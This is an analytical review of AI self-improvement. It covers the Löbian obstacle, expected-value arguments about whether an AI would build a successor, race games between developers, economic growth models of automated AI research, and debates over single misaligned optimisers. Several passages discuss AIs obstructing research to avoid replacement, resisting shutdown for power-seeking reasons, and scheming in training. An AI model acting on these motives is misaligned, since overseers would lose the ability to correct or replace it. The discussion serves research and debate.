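*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents can approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, it has to prove that building this successor is safe.

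An AI can't check every action its successor will ever take. If it could predict them all, it wouldn't need a more intelligent successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) examine how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The problem is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who saw that an author can't predict exactly what a character much cleverer than himself would do.

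Abstract reasoning can still help. The LessWrong wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could conclude that it was trying to win and was good at it. The agent might reason about its successor in the same way: "It will act only if it has proved that the action is safe. Whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe."

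The step that fails is "whatever it proves is true". The successor uses the agent's own axioms, so the agent would have to prove that those axioms never lead to a false conclusion. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 stands in the way. Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

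If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then by the theorem T could prove everything, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So if T is consistent, it can prove "if T proves this, it is true" only for statements it already proves. The agent therefore can't approve a successor's proofs in advance without knowing what they will be, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. But a cleverer successor is useful because it will find proofs the agent hasn't thought of.

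An agent can trust a successor that reasons from suitably weaker axioms. But that successor could trust only a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Relaxing the rules carelessly causes a different failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. For example, suppose an agent must press a button on some day of its choice. Each day's version of the agent does something else because it concludes that the next day's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so the button never gets pressed.

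Present-day systems act without waiting for proofs, so the obstacle doesn't stop them from building anything. It also affects an agent's trust in itself, not just in its successors. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't formally trust its own reasoning should believe even that its own continued existence is valuable. People can't prove their own reasoning sound either, but they trust themselves and their colleagues based on past results.

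Proof may still be useful for narrower purposes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that chosen properties can be established even as the program changes. A checker could examine each proof as it arrives, without guaranteeing the validity of all future ones. Someone would still have to state the properties precisely, and nobody knows how to do that for "shares my goals" in terms of a neural network's weights.

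Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that people deciding whether to trust an AI face a version of the same problem, and suggests that their version may be more important. Both people and AIs will usually have to decide without proof.

### What odds would an AI accept?

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of reaching its goal alone. A successor that shared the goal would have a 90% chance of reaching it, and a successor with a different goal would have none. If p is the chance that the successor shares the goal, building gives the AI an overall chance of 0.9p. It gains by building only if:

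0.9p > 0.3, so p > 1/3

An AI that thought it had a one-in-four chance of passing on its goal to a stronger AI would do better not to build one. Salib expects AIs to be in this situation at least until they solve alignment.

Competition can make building a successor the better choice. If rivals cut the AI's chance of succeeding alone to 10%, while a successor would have a 90% chance, the AI gains by building whenever p, the chance that the successor shares its goals, exceeds 1/9. At p = 0.12, building gives the AI a 10.8% chance of success against 10% alone, so a strictly rational AI would build, despite an 88% chance that the powerful new system would not share its goals. The effect is smaller if rivals also hinder the successor. For instance, if they cut the successor's chance from 90% to 45%, p must exceed 2/9.

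The effect would be similar if an AI's own developer planned to replace it. A model that expects to be retired next month has almost no chance of reaching a long-term goal alone, so even a small chance of a successor that shares the goal is worth taking. Salib treats the prospect of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct research, but it could equally be a reason to take part in the research and try to influence the next model.

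An AI could also wait and study alignment first. Suppose p is 0.4 now and would be 0.8 in a year. Building now gives a 36% chance of success, and building in a year gives 72% if the AI is still running and able to build. Assuming it has no chance otherwise, it should wait only if it is more than 50% likely to still be running and able to build by then.

### Safer upgrades and easier alignment

Several readers objected to a shorter version of the paper that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. They argued that an AI could become much more capable without risking its goals. One commenter said that if they were a mind running on a computer, they would happily accept faster processors, more memory or a built-in search engine, and that these upgrades might make them clever enough to check riskier changes. Another suggested that an AI could make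 temporary copies, delete each one when it finished its task, and forbid copies of copies.

Salib agreed that some improvements are safer than others, but thought the safe ones were less likely to transform what an AI can do. A copy could become a competitor if its goal referred to itself, such as to maximise the metal that it personally bends. He also argued that even making an AI faster might change its priorities, and that an AI seeking better hardware might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. The factory example doesn't fit an AI inside a large company well, because the company buys the chips and may already run many copies of the AI.

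Safe upgrades can strengthen Salib's conclusion about successors. If better hardware raises the AI's chance of succeeding alone from 30% to 60%, p must exceed 2/3 before building a successor makes sense. But this does little to reassure anyone worried about the AI itself, which has become more capable without building a successor. The upgrades could also help it learn how to pass on its goals, which would raise p.

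Aligning a stronger AI might also be easier for an AI than for people. An AI could start from its own weights, make a small change, test the result and keep a backup. In reply to a similar suggestion, Salib argued that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones and would refuse to go back. The AI could avoid this problem by leaving an unchanged copy in charge of the backup, at least while each new version was only slightly stronger. Tests might still miss a slow drift in goals, or a change that appeared only once the AI was much more capable.

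If an AI does have such advantages, it might learn to align its successors before people learn to align AI. In that case, Salib's reassurance about the dangerous orderings would no longer hold.

### Systems that build without weighing the choice

All of these calculations assume an AI with a goal that outlasts its current task, which a system that only optimizes for test scores doesn't have. Salib's paper is about AIs that rationally pursue their goals. In a footnote, he accepts that people might improve AI by using narrow systems that aren't aware of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement. His definition suits the classic argument he is answering, but it leaves out much of what could happen in a laboratory, where people set the goal and the AI does the work.

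Salib might reply that any general system capable of advanced AI research would also understand the risk to itself. It probably would, but it might not care. A model can explain accurately why a stronger model might have different goals and then help train one, because nothing in its training gave it a lasting goal to protect.

Other systems may build AI models because someone tells them to. One AI trained a small language model when Conitzer told it to, and it seemed "excited" when he asked for improvements, but that doesn't show that an AI would build a dangerous rival as readily.

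Companies have reason to favour systems that would build a stronger AI. If a model holds back on AI research, its results will be worse, and its developer can retrain it or use another. Repeated often enough, this would leave models that don't mind building successors, along with any that do mind but have other reasons to cooperate. Salib accepts that people might push AI past the human level whatever the AIs would prefer.

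### The developers' own game

If AI systems build a stronger AI only when told to, the companies and governments instructing them decide whether it gets built. People often describe their situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer heard some participants dispute this description at an AI safety event in October 2026, and he built a simple two-player game to find out when it holds.

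Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who does gains 1 but causes expected damage r to each player. If neither starts, both get 0. In one version the damage adds up, so two processes cause each player 2r. In the other, two processes are no more dangerous than one, for example because such processes either always end humanity or never do, and nobody knows which.

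| Damage | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| r = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| r = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither should start |
| r = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Stag Hunt |

*The numbers are your own payoffs. The other player's are the mirror image.*

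When damage adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. A player therefore gains by starting if r is below 1, but if r is above 1/2, both are worse off when both start than when neither does. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is above 1, a player loses by starting, even if its rival has already started.

In the Stag Hunt, each player wants to do what the other does. If one holds back, the other does better by holding back too. If one starts, the damage is coming anyway, and the other may as well collect the benefit. Both outcomes are stable, though both players prefer the one where nobody starts. Salib similarly suggests in a footnote that AI development may be a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

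Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is as flammable as they fear, one candle is enough to burn it down. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. It would still be odd for both to end up lighting candles, since not lighting them is the natural starting point. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours always used tiny, harmless candles, and now the shops sell only huge ones. AI companies may likewise expect one another to push ahead because they always have, even though the risk has changed.

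What an agreement must do depends on the type of game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise even when the other keeps to it, so a deal needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to start if it is confident that the other won't, so reliable ways to check on each other could be enough to make an agreement to slow down hold. If r is above 1 and damage adds up, each side should stop as soon as it understands the risk, even without a deal.

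Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2.

He also sets the value of the other player's success at zero. He says that his argument doesn't depend on this, but the boundaries do. Suppose a rival's success is worth -1/2 to you, perhaps because you lose business or military advantage. The game can then be a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 1/2 and 1, even when damage doesn't add up. Companies and governments that fear falling behind are therefore more likely to be in a Prisoner's Dilemma than his tables suggest.

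Nobody knows r. Conitzer's working group at the event tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Their answers ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others one that thinks in ways people can't follow at all.

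Developers who disagree about r could still make the same choice. Suppose one puts it at 1/4 and another at 3/2, and the damage is no greater if both build than if only one does. The first will start whatever the second does. The second thinks this is a terrible mistake, but once the first has started, the second loses 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by staying out, so it starts too.

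## Growth models of AI improving AI

A successor can be the first dangerous AI only if it is much more capable than its predecessor and arrives soon. Smaller or slower steps would give people more chance to catch faults early. Economists have long studied whether research that makes later research easier leads to ever faster growth, and several now apply their equations to AI.

### The basic equation

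Let S be the efficiency of AI software. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. R is the amount of research effort, and g is the growth rate of S:

g = θR^α S^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent α is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With α = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β reflects that the easiest improvements tend to come first. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises, so growth would keep slowing with a fixed team of human researchers. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced this kind of model in 1995, suggested that technology had kept growing because the population had too.

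Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of S doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S:

g ∝ S^α × S^(−β) = S^(α−β)

Growth speeds up if α is greater than β and slows down if α is smaller. This is usually expressed as the returns to research, r = α/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The threshold is r = 1. (This r is unrelated to the expected damage in Conitzer's game.)

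| α | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 | no limit |

*The last two columns are multiples of the time the first doubling takes.*

In the second row, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. The infinite series of doublings then takes 1/(1 − 0.93), or about 15 times as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling took six months, software would become infinitely efficient in seven and a half years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. People who use such models generally expect them to stop fitting reality before then.

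The first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, are more informative. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take 3.7 years when r is 1.2, five years when it is 1, and seven years when it is 0.8. Over this range, crossing the threshold makes less difference than the word "explosion" suggests. The length of the first doubling, which r doesn't determine, matters just as much.

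S also measures at most part of what matters. Ord points out that a model like this describes explosive growth in the amount of AI labour, without any AI becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But that means nobody has a proper model of an intelligence explosion, and having a thousand times as many copies of a mediocre researcher may never produce an idea that one good researcher would have.

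### Estimating the returns to research

α and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio, r, is easier. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have offset the growing difficulty, so α times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Dividing the growth rate of S by that of R gives r.

Some of the best-known estimates come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden started from historical data on machine learning and other software, adjusted the results by judgement, and put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They combined this with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They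 ran the model many times with different values and estimated a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

Progress would look very different at the two ends of that range of r. With α at 0.6, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take nearly twice as long as the last, while an r of 3.6 makes it take about a quarter less time. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader worried that the formal presentation would mislead people into thinking the estimates meaningfully constrain the forecast. The reader didn't object to sharing crude estimates, as long as the authors stressed how crude they were. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, and the model is more useful for finding out which guesses matter most.

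### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Forethought's model begins when AI can do all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial automation is already enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. In their simplest calibration, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

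return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

The return to research is again r. In the basic equation, the other two factors multiply to 1, because doubling S doubles the research effort. At present their product could be much less than 1, since people still do a lot of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, which gives an r of 1.

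The growth model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Across past AI models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has gone with a rise of roughly 6.5 points. The growth model assumes that better software has the same effect as more compute. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

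They have almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent Anthropic survey, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

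Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. That would be only 3% per point. Todd adds that AI progress also needs compute, so a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

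However, the average might not show a recent change. If the last eight points had produced the entire fourfold gain, each would have contributed 19%, which is above the threshold. With Greenblatt's figure, each would have contributed 6%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also depends heavily on the growth rate used in the formula, and other researchers have published quite different estimates of how fast software improves.

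| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training (the value used above) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

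*All rows assume that research effort triples each year.*

In the last row, the 9% from Anthropic's survey would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Greenblatt's 3% falls short in every row, so if his figure is closer to the truth, the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself holds up fairly well. Research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold a year the model assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than assumed and software isn't improving any faster, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

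### Chips for experiments

The basic equation treats AI researchers as the only input to research, but they also need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't supply more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

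Suppose labour makes up a third of research effort and experiments make up the rest. Another estimate puts researchers' pay at roughly a third of model development costs. If S doubles while the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Growth then speeds up only if r is above 3, which is near the top of Forethought's range.

Even this calculation allows extra thinking to partly make up for missing experiments. If it can't, because researchers learn what works mainly by training models and looking at the results, adding AI researchers stops helping once the chips are fully in use.

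The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much compute after S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests. All of research effort then grows with S again, and the threshold returns to r = 1. This depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. A company that has to test ideas at close to the scale of its next big model will need larger experiments as its models grow, which will cancel the reduction in compute per test.

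In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute for experiments from laboratories' responses to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would help only as far as there was enough compute to exploit it, and further AI research would not help until more chips arrived. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger while they worked. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good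 reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

The stock of chips can also grow. AI companies sell their models and use the income, along with a lot of investors' money, to buy more chips. In a fuller version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this economic loop can push AI past the threshold even if software improvements alone can't. However, the fuller version requires estimates of five more quantities, and the economic loop is slower because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

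### Harder ideas and Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires a very strong assumption about growth, and that those who expect one, including Bostrom, have given far too little evidence for that assumption.

One of Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over roughly the same period. On those figures, r is close to 5, even though each doubling of density took more work than the last.

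The growing difficulty of finding ideas, measured by β, doesn't by itself determine whether progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, progress would slow if the research workforce stayed fixed. AI research could avoid this slowdown because the AI it produces adds to the workforce. Still, an r of 5 for chips is weak evidence about AI software, where researchers may run out of good ideas much sooner.

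Present-day AI systems seem to run out of improvements quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let AI agents spend money on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. A stronger model might get further before stalling.

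Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's compute to zero, the total only halves. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like these to cause growth spurts, in which progress is fast while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows until AI can help with the rest.

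He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often led to modest gains in performance. For example, chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while computing power has grown exponentially. Ord's remarks on chess ratings weaken this argument. The rating scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, chess programs have improved exponentially. But the same difficulty affects claims that AI progress is speeding up, because they can depend on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed scale for it.

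Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that AI could become vastly more intelligent than people by improving itself. But the argument about dangerous successors requires only a system that can overpower humanity, and nobody knows how many doublings away that is.

### Slow training runs

In the basic equation, every improvement also takes effect immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a successor before that successor can do any research. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time, and his August 2026 paper is mainly about how much it matters.

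Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 1 and improves at a rate equal to the square of its current capability. If it improves continuously, its capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead improves in one step at the end of each unit of time, its capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This is faster than any exponential growth, but the capability is always finite.

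Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. An AI that gains one point per generation would meet both conditions if each generation took half as long as the last, but even enormous improvements every three months would not be enough, because the generations never get shorter.

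In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If they double the computers' speed in two years, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series ends in a singularity after four years. Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that similarly shorten their own training runs, but did not think the shortening could continue forever.

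Ord doesn't either. Some loops are very fast, as when an AI rewrites the software around it in seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better method of pre-training takes months, and developing new chip-making equipment can take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research and each round of improvement took less time, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

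His result also implies that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because that depends on the whole future course of growth. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would take it as the start of an explosion towards infinity, but growth could equally keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. The same limit applies to any estimate of r, although Ord accepts that a value above or below 1 is still some evidence.

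### Measured and guessed quantities

Reasonable estimates put the growth of the world's stock of AI chips at about 3.3 times a year, and the growth of the leading laboratories' staff at two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. The link between training compute and ECI scores is also fairly well established. Growth in software efficiency is harder to measure, and estimates of it vary widely. Measuring it has become harder since 2024 because there is little public information about how much compute newer models used.

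Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. They also have almost no data on how much research effort rises when those systems become more capable, and their conclusion depends most on that number. Companies could supply much of this data, for instance by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Ord suggests that governments could also require companies to report their generation times.

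Nobody can yet measure the shortest possible generation time, or how far software can improve on existing chips. For both, modellers have to guess.

### If the loop is slow

AI research could still speed up considerably if r is below 1. Suppose that software efficiency triples each year, a pace at which a thousandfold gain takes more than six years, and that full automation suddenly multiplies all research effort by ten. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.5 (r = 1.2), progress immediately becomes four times as fast and keeps accelerating, so the same gain takes about 14 months. With α = 0.4 and the same β (r = 0.8), progress becomes 2.5 times as fast and then gradually slows, so the gain takes three and a half years.

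Ord makes a similar point with a simpler case. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress. He thinks this alone could introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Progress was already fast before any such loop, and it sped up around 2024 by METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

Slower growth helps with some problems. People would have more time to study each model before it built the next, and a laboratory that found a fault would have less reason to fear that a rival a few months behind would overtake it. But slower growth wouldn't change how the successor got its goals. An honest predecessor can make the same mistake in a three-year project as in a three-month one, and the extra time helps only if someone looks for the mistake and can recognise it.

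A fast loop could also be less dangerous than its speed suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, rapid improvement in narrow abilities is more likely than rapid improvement in everything. Software efficiency could rise quickly, along with skill at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while AI remained poor at tasks where success is hard to define. Such a successor might be a brilliant AI researcher but know little about running a company or influencing a government. It could still be very good at breaking into computers, since a program can easily check whether a break-in worked. It could also discover a way for models to learn new skills from much less data, and the system it built next might then have broad abilities.

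## Arguments for and against expecting a single misaligned optimiser

The paperclip maximiser pursues one goal consistently and has no rival that can stop it. The growth models are relevant only to whether a system would have such rivals, since a fast enough self-improvement loop could put one system far ahead of the others. The claims that this system would pursue a single goal and that the goal would be a bad one rest on separate arguments, all of which critics have attacked.

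### The case for one optimiser

Coherence arguments start from the observation that inconsistent choices can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple, charging a penny each time. The agent then has the same apple and three pence less.

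In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that avoid such cycles. If an agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings meet three further consistency conditions, it acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score, called a utility function. Steve Omohundro applied similar reasoning to self-improving AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that such a system would detect its own inconsistencies and remove them because they waste resources, and that it would become an optimiser as a result.

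The argument then uses instrumental convergence to explain why the optimiser would be dangerous. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) states this thesis mathematically. In a simple case, an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is one of the three with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability is 99%. For most goals, staying on is therefore the better choice. However, the theorem describes agents that act optimally, and trained neural networks don't.

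The optimiser's goal also has to be misaligned. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, examined a counting argument for expecting this in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model that wants what its developers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training and act on the goal later. Since many more goals lead to scheming, training might be more likely to produce a schemer.

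The last part of the case for a single optimiser is that rivals could not stop the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first developer with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power. They expect automated research to give that developer a growing lead, and eventually weapons and defences good enough to neutralise every opponent easily. The paper quotes an Anthropic fund-raising document which predicted that the companies with the best 2025 and 2026 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". These experts assume that people will control the winning system. Others accept most of their forecast about speed but expect people to lose control, which would leave the AI itself with the overwhelming power.

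A developer's head start compounds only if growth accelerates and the follower can't simply copy the leader. If capability doubles every six months, a developer three months ahead always has 1.4 times its rival's capability. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same three-month lead gives the developer 1.4 times its rival's capability at first, 2 times when it completes its second doubling, and 4.8 times when it completes its fourth.

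### What the theorems leave open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to everything else. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a clever system will try to control anything. That conclusion requires the further assumption that the system cares about some simple feature of the world, such as the number of paperclips, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

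The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that an agent can fail to maximise expected utility without ever making choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday and a bicycle, and also none between the bicycle and the same holiday with £10 added. It could swap the holiday plus £10 for the bicycle, then swap the bicycle for the plain holiday, and lose £10. But even though it has no utility function, it can avoid this loss by never taking something worse than an option it has already turned down.

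John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in the same year that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance to fill them, so there is still some pressure towards a single ranking. Their argument supports a tendency towards coherence that depends on what the agent can foresee and commit to, which is much weaker than a theorem that every capable mind must be coherent.

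Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) criticised the counting argument by showing that the same reasoning gives a false result in another case. Suppose developers train a network on 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to answer the other 50, about a thousand trillion, and only one gets them all right. If counting were a reliable guide, networks would almost never do better than chance on questions they haven't seen, but they often do.

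Evan Hubinger, who had put forward a version of the counting argument himself, replied that the possibilities shouldn't all be counted equally, because training favours simple solutions. A network that learned 50 answers and then behaved randomly would be complicated to describe. A schemer might not be, because "pursue this goal and play along for now" could be about as simple as the intended behaviour. This reply answers the counterexample, but the dispute then depends on which dispositions are simple for a neural network to represent, and nobody knows how to measure that.

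The objections succeed against the claim that intelligence alone produces an optimiser. They are weaker against the prediction that companies will build one because systems that pursue goals are useful, a possibility Shah also allowed for. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes reinforcement learning as a process whose whole purpose is creating software that pursues goals creatively.

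### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a small team's AI might begin to improve itself and pass everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson agreed that growth could be fast, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. The world economy had gone from doubling roughly every thousand years under farming to doubling about every fifteen under industry, and he thought machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

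Hanson's reason was that innovations spread. Firms sell their products, staff change jobs, and competitors copy what works, so an inventor rarely keeps more than a modest share of the gain. To overtake the world by itself, a project would have to be better than everyone else at making nearly all the tools it used. Hanson also thought intelligence consists mostly of a vast amount of particular knowledge, which many groups would build up and trade, rather than a few deep insights that one group could keep.

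Yudkowsky replied that this record comes from a world in which the human brain stayed the same. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that does the redesigning, which no earlier invention had done. He pointed out that the biological differences between human and chimpanzee brains are fairly modest, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do. He also doubted that AI systems with different internal designs could trade pieces of their minds as firms trade parts.

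Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about part of what came next. Today's AI is trained on huge quantities of text and costs far more than a small team could pay, which fits Hanson's picture. But Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and the approach that worked was a general learning method that picks up many skills at once. Neither outcome shows what will happen when AI does the research. Leaks of ideas to competitors would slow a runaway leader only if they were fast compared with its growth, and a company that stopped selling its best models would leak less.

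### Services with no agent behind them

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the assumption that very capable AI would take the form of an agent. He started from the way people develop AI, building systems for particular tasks such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Each system stops when its task is done. AI research also consists of such tasks. As companies automate them one by one, AI improves faster and faster, but the improvement is spread across many tools. None of these tools needs to rewrite itself or have a goal beyond its current task.

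Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services on request. He accepted that people could build broad, long-running agents, but claimed that they wouldn't have to, and that bounded services could help monitor any agents they did build.

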